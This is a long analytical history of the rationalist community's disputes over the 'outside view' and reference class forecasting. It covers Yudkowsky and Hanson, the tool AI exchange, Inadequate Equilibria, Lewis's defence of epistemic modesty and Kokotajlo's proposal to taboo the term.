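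That reply is close to what Yudkowsky himself had told Hanson in 2005, that a class had to be obvious and that forecasters should not construct their own. In the dialogue, Phaecrinon treats disagreement about the class as a sign that no class will work well. Two people who each find a different class self-evident cannot argue any further, whereas two people who disagree about causes can discuss the same mechanism and perhaps test it. But Yudkowsky gave the last word to Plato, who makes the good objection that people might find mechanisms easier to argue about and still agree on something foolish, when either of two conflicting classes would have served them better.

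Hanson disliked the "Jesus-like parable". In *Parsing The Parable*, he denied having suggested that his outside view was the best one or that it trumped every inside view. He thought inside and outside views were typically about equally valuable.

### Climate scientists and bears

People who liked reference classes ran into the same difficulty. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), the LessWrong user taw asked how far to trust climate scientists. Mainstream scientists are usually right, but taw thought that scientists in highly politicised fields were wrong far more often, and that scientists who predicted doom were almost always wrong. Climate scientists arguably belong to all three classes. He saw no clear way to choose, and thought that anyone who tried hard enough could find a plausible class for any conclusion. People could agree beforehand on a class for the cost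 of public works, so the problem did not arise there, but he wondered whether it ruled out the method elsewhere.

Even the base rates within taw's classes were doubtful. The commenter Stuart Armstrong noted that taw's examples of politicised science were one-sided, since evolution, genetically modified crops and the supposed link between vaccines and autism are also politicised. Another reader asked whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not and most carnivorous predators are. taw answered that most carnivorous predators are probably tiny insects, and proposed the class of animals bigger than oneself. One commenter objected that people rarely get close to such animals, and another mentioned the hippopotamus.

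One commenter suggested taking the overlap between the classes, which is roughly Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works for bears, because people have met plenty of large carnivorous mammals, but for AI the overlap contains no past cases.

Yudkowsky remarked under the same post that many disputes between would-be rationalists ended in "a game of reference class tennis". He suspected that people's intuitions come from mental processes they can't inspect, so when they try to share an intuition they point to cases that look similar. His own rule was to stop comparing and examine the thing itself. taw replied that even a fairly bad reference class was far more reliable than the best inside view anyone could realistically expect. He also asked for evidence that Yudkowsky's weak inside view did better than chance, and Yudkowsky had none to offer.

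### taw's case against the singularity

Six weeks later, on 8 January 2010, taw was more confident. He wrote that finding the right class might be difficult, but that it was still much more reliable than guessing without one. He then applied the method to several beliefs that he was puzzled to find on LessWrong. By his count, the many predictions of a new world, good or evil, had been right 0% of the time, and so had beliefs in almost omnipotent beings and promises of eternal life. The record of promises of eternal life counted against cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Predictions that relied on technology nobody was close to building had perhaps done slightly better. He invited readers to name a class in which a singularity looked likely, and doubted that they could.

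Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said also had a success rate of zero, and added "PONG". One commenter pointed out that this class didn't fit, because someone who doubts that a singularity will happen can still expect plenty of change. Other readers listed new worlds that had arrived, such as those brought by farming and the Industrial Revolution. taw answered that those changes had been slow and gradual.

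Many of these counterexamples were also irrelevant, because taw had asked about predictions and his critics replied with events. Farming transformed human life, but there is no record of anyone predicting it. A forecaster could reasonably use past predictions to judge how far to trust people who predict a new world, and also use past events, such as Hanson's growth modes, to estimate how often such changes come and how large they are.

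taw's zeros were weaker than they looked in another way. One commenter, who put the chance that cryonics would work at 5% or more, said that taw would have to show that substantially fewer than 5% of similar forecasts had come true. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, *n* failures and no successes leave the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). That is 5% after 18 failures and 1% after 98. The failures must also be comparable, and it is hard to see why a prophet's mistake about the Last Judgement should count against a forecast about computers.

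Yudkowsky's more serious reply was that reference classes work well when a forecaster has a dozen examples "no more dissimilar to your new case than they are to each other". But someone looking 20 years ahead has perhaps a hundred candidate classes, and choosing one amounts to assuming the conclusion. He asked how often anyone had successfully forecast that far ahead by picking a convenient class.

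A commenter answered that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal, food or oil to end economic growth, and that anyone who had looked instead at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2 to 3% a year. Yudkowsky countered with the examples of nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing and the internet. He thought people who reasoned about the technology in these cases had done better than people who said such things never happen. The commenter replied that none of these had changed the trend in growth.

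They were talking about different quantities. A growth rate averages over thousands of inventions, so a single invention rarely changes it noticeably, and the average doesn't help predict whether a particular machine will work. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will change the average itself. The commenter conceded that the Industrial Revolution, which did change it, was a better counterexample.

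### Yudkowsky's argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky gave his full answer on 24 February 2010 in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He used "conversation halter" to mean an argument that is supposed to end the debate and implies a penalty for continuing it. He accepted that people should sometimes stop collecting arguments, for instance when repeated experiments have settled a question or when someone defends an improbable idea with no evidence, but he denied that naming a reference class for AI justified stopping.

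Yudkowsky started from the kind of case the experiments support. Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, but finished them one, one and two days early. She now plans to finish the next one eight days early. He would predict one day, and if she said this time was different, he would offer her a bet. The earlier assignments resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and the same forces probably shape them all. He compared the new assignment to another ball drawn from a barrel after seeing many balls come out of it.

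This was the criterion he had refused to give Hanson in 2005. It describes reasonably well when a reference class is safe, although even homework does not always meet it. Students in the 1994 tutorial experiment finished several days earlier than their usual pattern implied. But the criterion is too strict as a limit on where reference classes are useful. A commenter reminded Yudkowsky of Tetlock's earlier research, in which simple statistical rules generally beat experts on political events, and said that dwelling on homework was something of a caricature. Yudkowsky had not read Tetlock's book. He suspected that someone had built the rules after the fact, and he blamed the experts' poor record on bad incentives. The Good Judgment Project later weakened his position, because volunteers whose training included comparison classes made better forecasts about wars and governments, which vary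 much more than homework assignments do. But most of those questions resolved within about a year, and nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts decades ahead.

Yudkowsky's next premise was that AI has no such set of past cases. He listed the doubling times of Hanson's growth modes, from which Hanson had inferred that the next economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky found this inference interesting but thought the cases were too far apart. He objected more strongly to the claim that a forecaster should accept the estimate and distrust any argument about how a self-improving AI would work. The support he found for that claim was again the example of students who hand in their homework later than planned.

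That is the most persuasive step in the post. The experiments show that people are too optimistic about their own plans, but a separate argument is needed to show that they are also too confident about what a new kind of machine would do. His similarity criterion is less decisive against Hanson than he made it sound. Brains, farms and factories differ so much that AI may be no less similar to them than they are to one another, in which case Hanson's class meets the criterion as worded. But such a mixed class, with so few members, should give a very wide range of forecasts.

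The third premise was that rival reference classes give opposite forecasts. Yudkowsky added a class of his own, huge changes in how design happens, to show how easily one could be made. Its two existing members were the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and it implied that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative".

| Player | Reference class | Examples | Forecast |
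|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | The apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Jumps in the rate of growth | Farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in how design happens | The origin of life, human design | One AI races ahead of everyone else |

He wrote that whatever happened, people could say afterwards that it had resembled one of these and not the others. But one commenter noted that an economy doubling every week or two would itself be a kind of "foom", so Hanson's outside view and Yudkowsky's inside view roughly agreed on speed. They differed about whether a single project would end up in control, which other commenters thought mattered far more.

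From these premises Yudkowsky concluded that the choice of class already contains the forecast. In the comments he argued that people look for a class that supports what they already believe, then call the result the outside view, which hides their reasons for choosing that class. His exchange with Hanson illustrated the problem. Hanson said that the obvious class for meeting aliens was previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why he did not instead extrapolate from contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens, since Hanson had reasoned much like that when he predicted that AIs would trade with people.

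The accusation of working backwards fits Hanson's growth modes less well. He had published them ten years before the 2008 debate, and they implied a much stranger future than most economists expected.

Hanson's main reply was that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He argued that every forecast relies on abstractions, and that what matters is how well grounded they are. An outside view mostly uses surface features that many people have already found useful, while an inside view uses concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. He told Yudkowsky to state what detail "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and to look at how well other people had done with these concepts. This answers the charge of assuming the conclusion by extending it to both sides, since someone who decides that self-improvement is the important fact about AI has also settled much of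 the forecast. Yudkowsky answered that they should list the underlying events as bare facts and see how much these implied about AI. He thought farming would then imply very little. Neither went on to examine how well Yudkowsky's preferred concepts had worked in the past.

### Whether anyone had tried to end the discussion

Hanson also thought the post's title was unfair. He had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had continued to do so long after publishing his forecast. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt discussion, but said that he had done so in *Outside View of Singularity*, and that taw had done so more blatantly.

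Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky had confused predicting that a certain kind of evidence would be weak with refusing to hear it. Hanson had only made the prediction, and had in effect told Yudkowsky which arguments were likely to persuade him. Yudkowsky wrote that if people are allowed to discuss his arguments but lose prestige for relying on them, that is not much better than forbidding the discussion. The commenter replied that calling anyone's evidence poor carries the same implied threat.

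The commenter had the stronger argument. Hanson had said in 2008 that both views deserved weight, and taw had invited counterexamples and asked readers whether reference classes ever fail. Yudkowsky had more reason to complain about the remark that people take inside views to show off inside knowledge, since it offers a motive for an argument without answering it.

A further objection came from a reader who saw reference class forecasting as a way of deliberately ignoring some evidence to compensate for flaws in human judgment. The reader argued that anyone who recommends it should first show that the flaw is present. Hanson saw no reason to put the burden of proof on one side, since each view leaves something out. The reader replied that they differed only in degree, over how widely the evidence for optimism bias applies, and that this was an empirical question.

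### The tool AI exchange

The argument resumed in 2012 with a new opponent, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He had criticised the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He expected advanced AI to develop the same way because most software does.

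In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's base rate by listing software that acts without asking permission. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that advises them because it is the part they see, and that programmers keep a human in the loop only when the advice is worth the delay, which it usually isn't. This was a better way to contest a reference class than anything in the 2010 dispute, because he counted cases that Karnofsky had left out and explained why people would overlook them.

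Karnofsky pointed out in the comments that ordinary software developers had repeatedly overcome the sort of problem Yudkowsky raised. Yudkowsky said that arguments of the form "X is like Y" tended to end with someone "taking my reference class and going home". He preferred to ask what would happen if people built a particular design.

A commenter accused Yudkowsky of winning at reference class tennis while pretending not to play. The commenter said he had put AI in the class of things that people should reason about only from low-level details, ignoring the record of anything similar. Yudkowsky replied, "And atheism is a religion, and bald is a hair color." He then defined reference class tennis by three features: everyone has a different favourite class, the new case is less like the members of the class than they are like each other, and the speaker uses the class to shut down counterarguments.

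Yudkowsky was right that reasoning from causes is not the same as choosing a base rate for AI. But he still needed reason to think that causal reasoning works on questions like this one, and that would have to come from its past record. Plato, a character in Yudkowsky's own dialogue, makes the same point about engineers, whose calculations people trust because earlier ones succeeded.

The commenter, who had often agreed with Yudkowsky about outside views and had come to like the phrase, also objected that his definition made reference class tennis bad reasoning from the start. Accusing someone of it therefore assumed that they were wrong, and the phrase had itself become a way to end discussion. Yudkowsky admitted that he had seen only small and forgivable traces of the third feature in Karnofsky. The phrase remained in use anyway, and LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* uses it to summarise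 Yudkowsky's side of the dispute with Hanson.

Both men turned out to be partly right about tool AI. The first widely used language models were chatbots that answered questions and left the user to act. Developers then built agents that write and run software on their own, largely for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

### Hanson's dataset and Muehlhauser's compromise

In November 2009, when taw asked for evidence about the weak inside view, Hanson suggested a way to settle the general question. He wanted someone to collect past topics and record what each style of analysis had suggested at the time and who now appeared to have been right. A statistical analysis could then show which methods worked. He was sceptical of the weak inside view but said he would defer to such data, and he acknowledged that this meant taking an outside view of which view to trust. A fair comparison would have to use only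 reference classes that people had named before the outcome, since anyone can find a suitable one afterwards.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave one such case in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). For decades, chips had become steadily faster at carrying out one instruction after another. The trend had survived several changes of hardware, so an outside view suggested that it would survive the next. An inside view suggested that it would end around 2005, because engineers were not reducing the energy used per computation fast enough to prevent overheating, and it ended in 2004.

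A reader suspected hindsight, so a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the industry's official roadmaps. They showed that the industry had identified the main cause, electric current leaking through ever smaller transistors, well in advance, and had expected the danger to arrive between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the trend would stop, and roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that proved much too high, though these were described as targets. In 2008 Yudkowsky could not think of a case in which the two methods conflicted. This is one, and it mildly favours causal reasoning, though engineers in this field understood the parts far better than anyone understands intelligence.

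Muehlhauser proposed that forecasters consult several reference classes and other simple models, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result for anything specific they knew about the case. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual taste in food, then adjust if they had just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet. He also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that nobody could present one class as the only candidate.

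He called this "combination" rather than "averaging" for a technical reason. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model that fits best, even if every model is wrong and a mixture would do better. Monteith and colleagues (2011), whose work Muehlhauser cited, assigned probabilities to mixtures of models instead and got more accurate predictions in their tests.

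But they had data from which to learn the mixture, whereas forecasters of AI have no past singularities to learn from. Suppose, with invented figures, that taw's class gives a 1% chance of radical change this century, Hanson's gives 50% and Yudkowsky's gives 90%. Equal weights produce 47%. Giving taw's class 80% of the weight and splitting the rest equally produces 15%, while doing the same for Yudkowsky's class produces 77%. Combining the classes keeps everyone's estimate away from zero, where taw had ended up, but most of the original disagreement remains as a disagreement about weights.

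One of Muehlhauser's readers thought that forecasters could avoid reference class tennis by settling on a list of outside views before framing the question, much as taw had said of public works. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by a superforecaster, also recommended consulting several models, but a commenter replied that the hard part was still deciding which to use.

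## Inadequate Equilibria and the case against deferring to outside opinion

A forecaster who cannot choose between reference classes can still adopt the opinion of someone better placed to know. By 2017 some people in the rationalist community and the overlapping effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways of doing good, were calling this an outside view too. Yudkowsky thought they deferred to others far too much, and attacked the habit in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017).

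This dispute was about classes of people, rather than classes of events as in the earlier one. Someone who disagrees with a central bank can examine the bank's policy or ask how often amateurs who disagree with central banks are right. The second approach applies a base rate to one's own judgment.

### Modest epistemology

Yudkowsky used "modest epistemology" for a family of arguments that people should not expect to do better than others, since they might be deluding themselves. The first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, gives the extreme example of the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed following majority opinion on most questions unless there was a convincing reason not to. The usual argument for modesty is that if you conclude an expert has poor standards because their opinion sounds wrong to you, the expert can conclude the same about you.

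Yudkowsky instead asked whether anyone would already have corrected the supposed mistake. A $20 bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake, because otherwise someone would have taken it. He thought the relative prices of large companies' shares over a few months were like the bill in the station. Many well-paid people search for errors in these prices and quickly learn whether they were right. Anyone who finds an error can profit by trading on it, which also corrects the price. Yudkowsky said emphatically that he did not expect to beat that process.

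Those conditions often fail elsewhere. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from getting it right, or may have no way to tell which of their critics knows the answer. Sometimes a system has several faults at once and nobody can fix it alone. Yudkowsky therefore wanted people to work out case by case how far to trust expert opinion in a field. This is inside-view reasoning about the experts themselves, since it means predicting their reliability from their incentives rather than their track record.

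### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example came from a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He had wanted to estimate how fast a technologically advanced economy can grow, and refused to use Japan because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know that, since Japan's population was ageing, slow growth had other possible causes, and macroeconomists have a poor record of prediction. John had shown him to be wrong before, and later won money from him by betting that AI would improve on certain measures faster than Yudkowsky expected.

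Yudkowsky began by arguing that the bank's governors would earn no bonus if the economy grew by an extra trillion dollars, and that no outsider could set the money supply in their place. Investors who noticed the mistake could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected it. A very costly error could therefore last for years, even if many people knew about it.

That showed only that the bank might be wrong, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have been surprised to find it competent either. He relied on economists with blogs, such as Scott Sumner, to decide that it was wrong. He had seen some of them make correct predictions, and their reasoning seemed sound as far as he could follow it.

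In 2013 the bank's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, the economy immediately grew by 2.3% after a period of falling output. He thought this confirmed that the old policy had been a disaster.

His account of the result was wrong. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, used official figures to show that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession a few years earlier. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. The bank also did not produce lasting inflation near its 2% target, at least until 2022. Before the book came out, Hausman and Wieland (2015) had already found that the policy weakened the yen and raised share prices but had muted effects outside financial markets. They put growth between late 2012 and mid-2015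 at 0.9% a year.

Sumner responded that the new policy had helped, though he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. He also said Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett himself thought the bank should probably have printed more money. So Yudkowsky may well have picked the right economists. But he chose this example because he thought events had proved him right, and he misread those events even though the figures were public. That counts against his claim that a careful outsider can settle such a question without much self-doubt. His analysis of the incentives is less affected, because it explains how a central bank could keep making a mistake and doesn't depend on what happened in 2013.

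### The chapter on theory and observation

In *Blind Empiricism*, another chapter of the book, Yudkowsky discussed people who had become wary of theories in general. He thought they had taken two sound lessons too far. One came from the planning research, including the study of Christmas shoppers. The other was Tetlock's finding that political experts who explain everything with one big theory ("hedgehogs") forecast worse than those who draw on many smaller observations ("foxes"). Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with three conversations, warning that his versions were unfair to the other people.

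In the first, he asked to see the code for certain AI experiments before he learned the results, so that he could predict them. To his surprise, people objected. He suspected that they took "making a prediction" to be a substitute for doing the experiment. He wanted to predict the results because a theory can fail a test only if its supporters have said beforehand what they expect. Someone who collects results without predicting them learns which things look alike but not why.

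The second conversation was with the founder of a web company who wanted to release a crude early version to users as soon as possible. Yudkowsky predicted that users would not want it, because it was not yet the best available tool for any task they had. He argued that the founder would learn very little if people rejected a product that nobody had reason to want.

The third was about a reference class. Another founder, whose physical product Yudkowsky disguised as "Snowshoes", expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, "Flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products quite differently, and asked how many people would benefit from a better Snowshoe. The founder thought the question would lead to fantasizing.

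The founder had also taken his prices from the Flipper industry, where preassembled "Deluxe" models sold for much more than "Basic" ones that were easy to assemble. From those prices he concluded that a Basic Snowshoe would not earn enough to be worth shipping and that a Deluxe one would cost too much to ship. Yudkowsky asked why the price difference had lasted. Perhaps price-conscious buyers all chose Basic, leaving only people who didn't care about price to buy Deluxe. In that case the founder could learn little from average Flipper prices about what his own customers, who mostly did not buy Flippers, would pay.

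This is a better argument against a reference class than saying the new case is unique. Yudkowsky named a mechanism that might have produced the average and a reason to doubt it applied to Snowshoes, and the founder could have checked both. But Yudkowsky did not report how the company fared, so the example shows how to question a base rate without showing that his answer was more accurate.

As he had in 2008, he recommended base rates for familiar tasks such as Christmas shopping and distrusted them for new kinds of cases. He now added that people cannot learn from observation without theories, so a forecaster should build a rough model, test it and be ready to drop it.

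He also admitted that dropping a theory is hard. He had spent a decade learning not to rationalise, and accepted that people without that skill might be better off avoiding big theories. Even so, he would rather see twenty aspiring rationalists "fail painfully" until one acquired the skill than have nobody acquire it. That may be sensible for a community that needs a few original thinkers, but it is poor advice for an individual who wants an accurate forecast, since nineteen of the twenty fail in his example.

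Several readers defended the founders. Sarah Constantin, a data scientist, thought the Snowshoe maker was right not to bet his company on a chain of reasoning he had heard once in conversation. She sets her own freelance prices by guessing and seeing what people will pay. She also doubted that anyone works without theories, because deciding what to test requires one, even if the person thinks of it as common sense.

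### Gregory Lewis's defence of modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) appeared the day after Yudkowsky posted his first chapter online. Lewis argued that people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other person who is equally likely to be right. Where there are experts, he argued, people should adopt the view that an idealised consensus of those experts would hold.

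Lewis imagined two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence about a particular tree. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since they also know that they are equally reliable. If Adam moved the average back towards his own figure because he found the shape of the leaves very convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he already allowed for them in his 80%.

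The case for averaging gets stronger as the group grows. If *n* people make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is an individual's divided by √*n*, so the average of 100 guesses is ten times as accurate as a single guess. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of just 0.25, the average of 100 guesses is only about twice as accurate as a single guess, and adding more people barely helps. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may well have errors that correlated.

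Lewis saw that modesty could make opinions less independent. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40%. The average of these opinions is 53%. But if Beatrice hears Adam's estimate and reports 60%, the average of the reported figures is 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. Lewis therefore recommended keeping two numbers, one for how things look "by my lights" and one for "all things considered". People should usually publish the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and rely on the second. A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory while accepting that it is probably wrong. The distinction is useful even to forecasters who reject the rest of his argument.

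Lewis also argued persuasively that dismissing experts takes more than showing that they are biased or have bad incentives. The critic also has to answer the question "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so do amateurs, who know less economics. Yudkowsky could not answer that question by analyzing the Bank of Japan's incentives, and he had to rely on his judgment of which bloggers to trust. Lewis added his impression, without counting cases, that even the most admired contrarians were wrong more often than right, like venture capitalists whose few successes pay for many failures.

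Lewis's position is weakest when it is unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that no bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. A layperson who wanted to defer needed some understanding of the subject to decide whether the question was really about explosives or about physics. Lewis conceded that such choices start to look like an inside view and make strong modesty work less well. Choosing which group of experts to defer to is a form of the reference class problem.

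The same difficulty arose in the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*. One reader thought AI researchers' arguments against worrying about AI were weak, and asked why he should move towards their opinion. Lewis answered that he would still move towards the sceptical researchers, because people who side with experts do better on the whole than people who don't. But he also called AI the rationalist community's "one big win". People who had followed his advice would have been slower to reach it, and he acknowledged this drawback of modesty in general terms.

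Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested in the same discussion that the two sides disagreed about how often institutions fail and how well people can judge their own competence, but hardly at all about ideal reasoning. Lewis reduced this to two claims that Yudkowsky needed: that experts are often wrong in ways a reasonable outsider could improve on, and that the outsider can reliably identify those cases. He thought the book offered weak evidence for both. Its argument about Japan came from a recognised authority, and its other main success was a home treatment for winter depression, using 130 light bulbs, that Yudkowsky had tried only on his wife.

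Carl Shulman, whom Lewis had thanked for his help with the essay, took a position between them. He credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions fail and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do. He also pointed out that nobody can tell who counts as an equal or a superior on a question without learning a fair amount about it. That seems right, so a forecaster can't defer sensibly without doing some of the work that deference was supposed to save.

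### What a crackpot could say

The objection Yudkowsky heard most often was that any crackpot could use his argument, since a crackpot also believes that the experts have bad incentives and that his own methods are better. Yudkowsky replied with a programmers' saying that nobody has ever invented a language in which it is difficult to write bad code. He thought that a determined fool can likewise misuse any advice about reasoning, and that advice designed to stop fools will be worse for everyone else.

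He added that modesty requires people to ignore what they know about themselves. Suppose people are dreaming a third of the time that they believe they are awake. If you considered only that belief, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep at 33%. But you have other evidence, and the fact that dreamers can't use it properly is no reason for you to ignore it. This argument works well against a rule that puts everyone who feels confident into one class, but less well against Lewis, who gave more weight to people with more knowledge or a better record. It is also much easier to tell that you are awake than that you reason better than economists.

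Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known bloggers, argued for modesty in a review that was otherwise full of praise. His father used to leave sales presentations for holiday time-shares convinced that he should buy one. Each time, the family reminded him that buyers nearly always regretted it. Eventually he learned to refuse even though he still found the pitch convincing. Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperform others and accomplish great things. Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because the benefit of modesty is that people avoid mistakes, and nobody notices the mistakes they avoid.

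Alexander agreed that modesty can go too far. Creationists and biologists each think their own side is better qualified to judge evolution, and it would be absurd to give them even odds for that reason. But he did not think Yudkowsky had explained how to tell such cases from the time-shares. The book assumes that its readers are more rational than average and so can trust themselves more. Alexander compared it to an investment guide that tells readers they are brilliant at picking stocks and is mailed only to Warren Buffett. He thought the assumption was probably true of Yudkowsky's readers, but a reader for whom it was false would find the book just as convincing.

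Yudkowsky himself warned in *Living in an Inadequate World*, an earlier chapter, that sloppy reasoners will find a broken system wherever they look, and will end up dismissing physicists on the Higgs boson. He recommended checking one's judgments against results whenever possible, so one reader suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament run by IARPA and try to qualify as a superforecaster. Another replied that a person can study good forecasting without being good at it. That is true of someone who only teaches methods, but Yudkowsky also claimed to know which experts to disbelieve, and a record of scored predictions would have been much better evidence of that than his Bank of Japan example.

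## The proposal to stop saying "outside view"

By 2017 rationalists were using "outside view" to mean both counting past cases and deferring to other people, and the phrase later gained more meanings. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, proposed that they stop using the phrase, which he had been recommending two years earlier.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

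In 2019 Kokotajlo summarised the tournament research in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. He concluded that people should imitate the best forecasters, which meant "using the outside view far more than we would naturally be inclined".

He knew that results on short-range geopolitical questions were not direct evidence about AI. He recommended the method anyway, because people who were accurate on one kind of question tended to be accurate on others, which suggested a general skill. Few later enthusiasts mention the doubt he raised in a footnote, that forecasters who used comparison classes may have scored well partly because questions with a good comparison class are easier.

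On 17 June 2021 Kokotajlo published *Taboo "Outside View"*, which opens with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so anyone trying to understand one has to use outside-view considerations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and a takeoff is the transition from AGI to far superhuman AI. Kokotajlo thought the remark was exactly backwards. If people had lived through many takeoffs, the record would help them predict the next one.

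A commenter defended the remark, arguing that someone who has never seen a takeoff also has no good model of one, so loosely similar cases might still be the best guide. Kokotajlo answered that models often work in completely new situations, such as the first Moon landing. Yudkowsky had also cited the Moon rocket in 2008, but as a case where engineers could calculate every part precisely, which nobody can do for a takeoff.

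### What "taboo" means on LessWrong

In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using it or obvious clues like "bat" and "pitch". Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) uses the same rule to resolve arguments. In its example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Once they stop using the word "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and the other says that nobody hears it, and they find that they agree.

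The technique can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would say AI would arrive within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might discover that they were predicting very different things.

According to LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo*, the ban also covers synonyms, so that nobody can replace one vague label with another. A person usually asks to taboo a word for the rest of one conversation, but Kokotajlo wanted people to taboo both "outside view" and "inside view" permanently.

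### The two lists

Kokotajlo listed everything he could remember people describing as an outside or inside view. He relied on what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people, so his lists show the range of meanings but not how common each one was.

| Method | What the forecaster does | What people call it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Uses the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases | Outside view |
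| Trend extrapolation | Extends a measured curve, such as world output | Outside view |
| Foxy aggregation | Answers the question by several methods and averages the results, choosing the weights by intuition | Outside view |
| Bias correction | Shifts an estimate to offset a suspected bias | Outside view |
| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of a survey, a market or a large community | Outside view |
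| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Doubts a claim because it sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult | Outside view |
| Priors | Starts from how likely the event seemed beforehand, sometimes by intuition alone | Outside view |
| Gears-level model | Works out how the parts of a system produce the result | Inside view |
| Any other model | Calculates from stated assumptions, for example that the computation AI requires falls a hundredfold each decade | Inside view |
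| Deference to the few | Adopts the view of a handful of trusted people | Inside view |
| Detailed imagining | Pictures a future system and judges by intuition what it could do | Inside view |
| Trend extrapolation with a reason | Extends a curve and argues that this curve is the one that matters | Inside view |
| Subject expertise | Draws on experience in a field such as neuroscience | Inside view |
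| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when developers could afford it | Both |

Some of these divisions are hard to defend. Deferring to a thousand experts counts as an outside view and deferring to three counts as an inside view, though both mean relying on other people's judgment. Extending a curve changes category if the forecaster explains why they chose that curve.

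Cotra's model appears on both lists because people compare it with different things. It looks like an inside view next to a forecast that only extends the growth of the world economy, because it contains far more detail about how developers build AI. Compared with simply adopting the opinion of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, it looks like an outside view. One reader suggested that "outside view" had always been relative in this way, and meant relying more on broad patterns and less on mechanism than whatever people were discussing at the time. Moore's Law is the outside view in a discussion of how a computer chip works. If people are discussing a growth trend, the outside view might be that they are unlikely to be living at the most important moment in history. The reader accepted that a term whose meaning shifts like this is usually worth replacing with the name of the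 method.

Kokotajlo thought "outside view" had originally meant only reference class forecasting. He admitted that the newer meanings were connected, since even an intuition might come from unconsciously matching a case to similar ones. But he thought he could sort the things people called "outside view" and "inside view" into several other pairs of lists that made at least as much sense.

Kokotajlo's lists were also incomplete. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* describes people who use the terms for first-person and third-person perspectives, as when a depressed patient explains their behaviour by reasons and a psychiatrist explains it by brain chemistry. Kokotajlo soon met another meaning, when an AI safety researcher used "inside view" for his real reason for proposing a project. Unlike Kokotajlo, the researcher thought the term covered any method except reference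 class forecasting.

### Three ways to say it precisely

Kokotajlo complained that when people said something was unlikely "on the outside view", he could not tell how they had reached that conclusion or how well their reasoning supported it. When he asked, he found that some had used a reference class and a dataset, as the researcher Tom Davidson did for his forecast of transformative AI, while others only meant that the idea sounded strange.

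Suppose someone says, "On the outside view, AI won't take over most scientific research within ten years." With invented figures, the speaker might mean any of the following:

- "People have tried to automate 40 skilled professions, and 4 of those attempts succeeded within ten years."
- "In a survey of AI researchers, 80% expected it to take longer than ten years."
- "It sounds like science fiction, and I distrust claims that sound like that."

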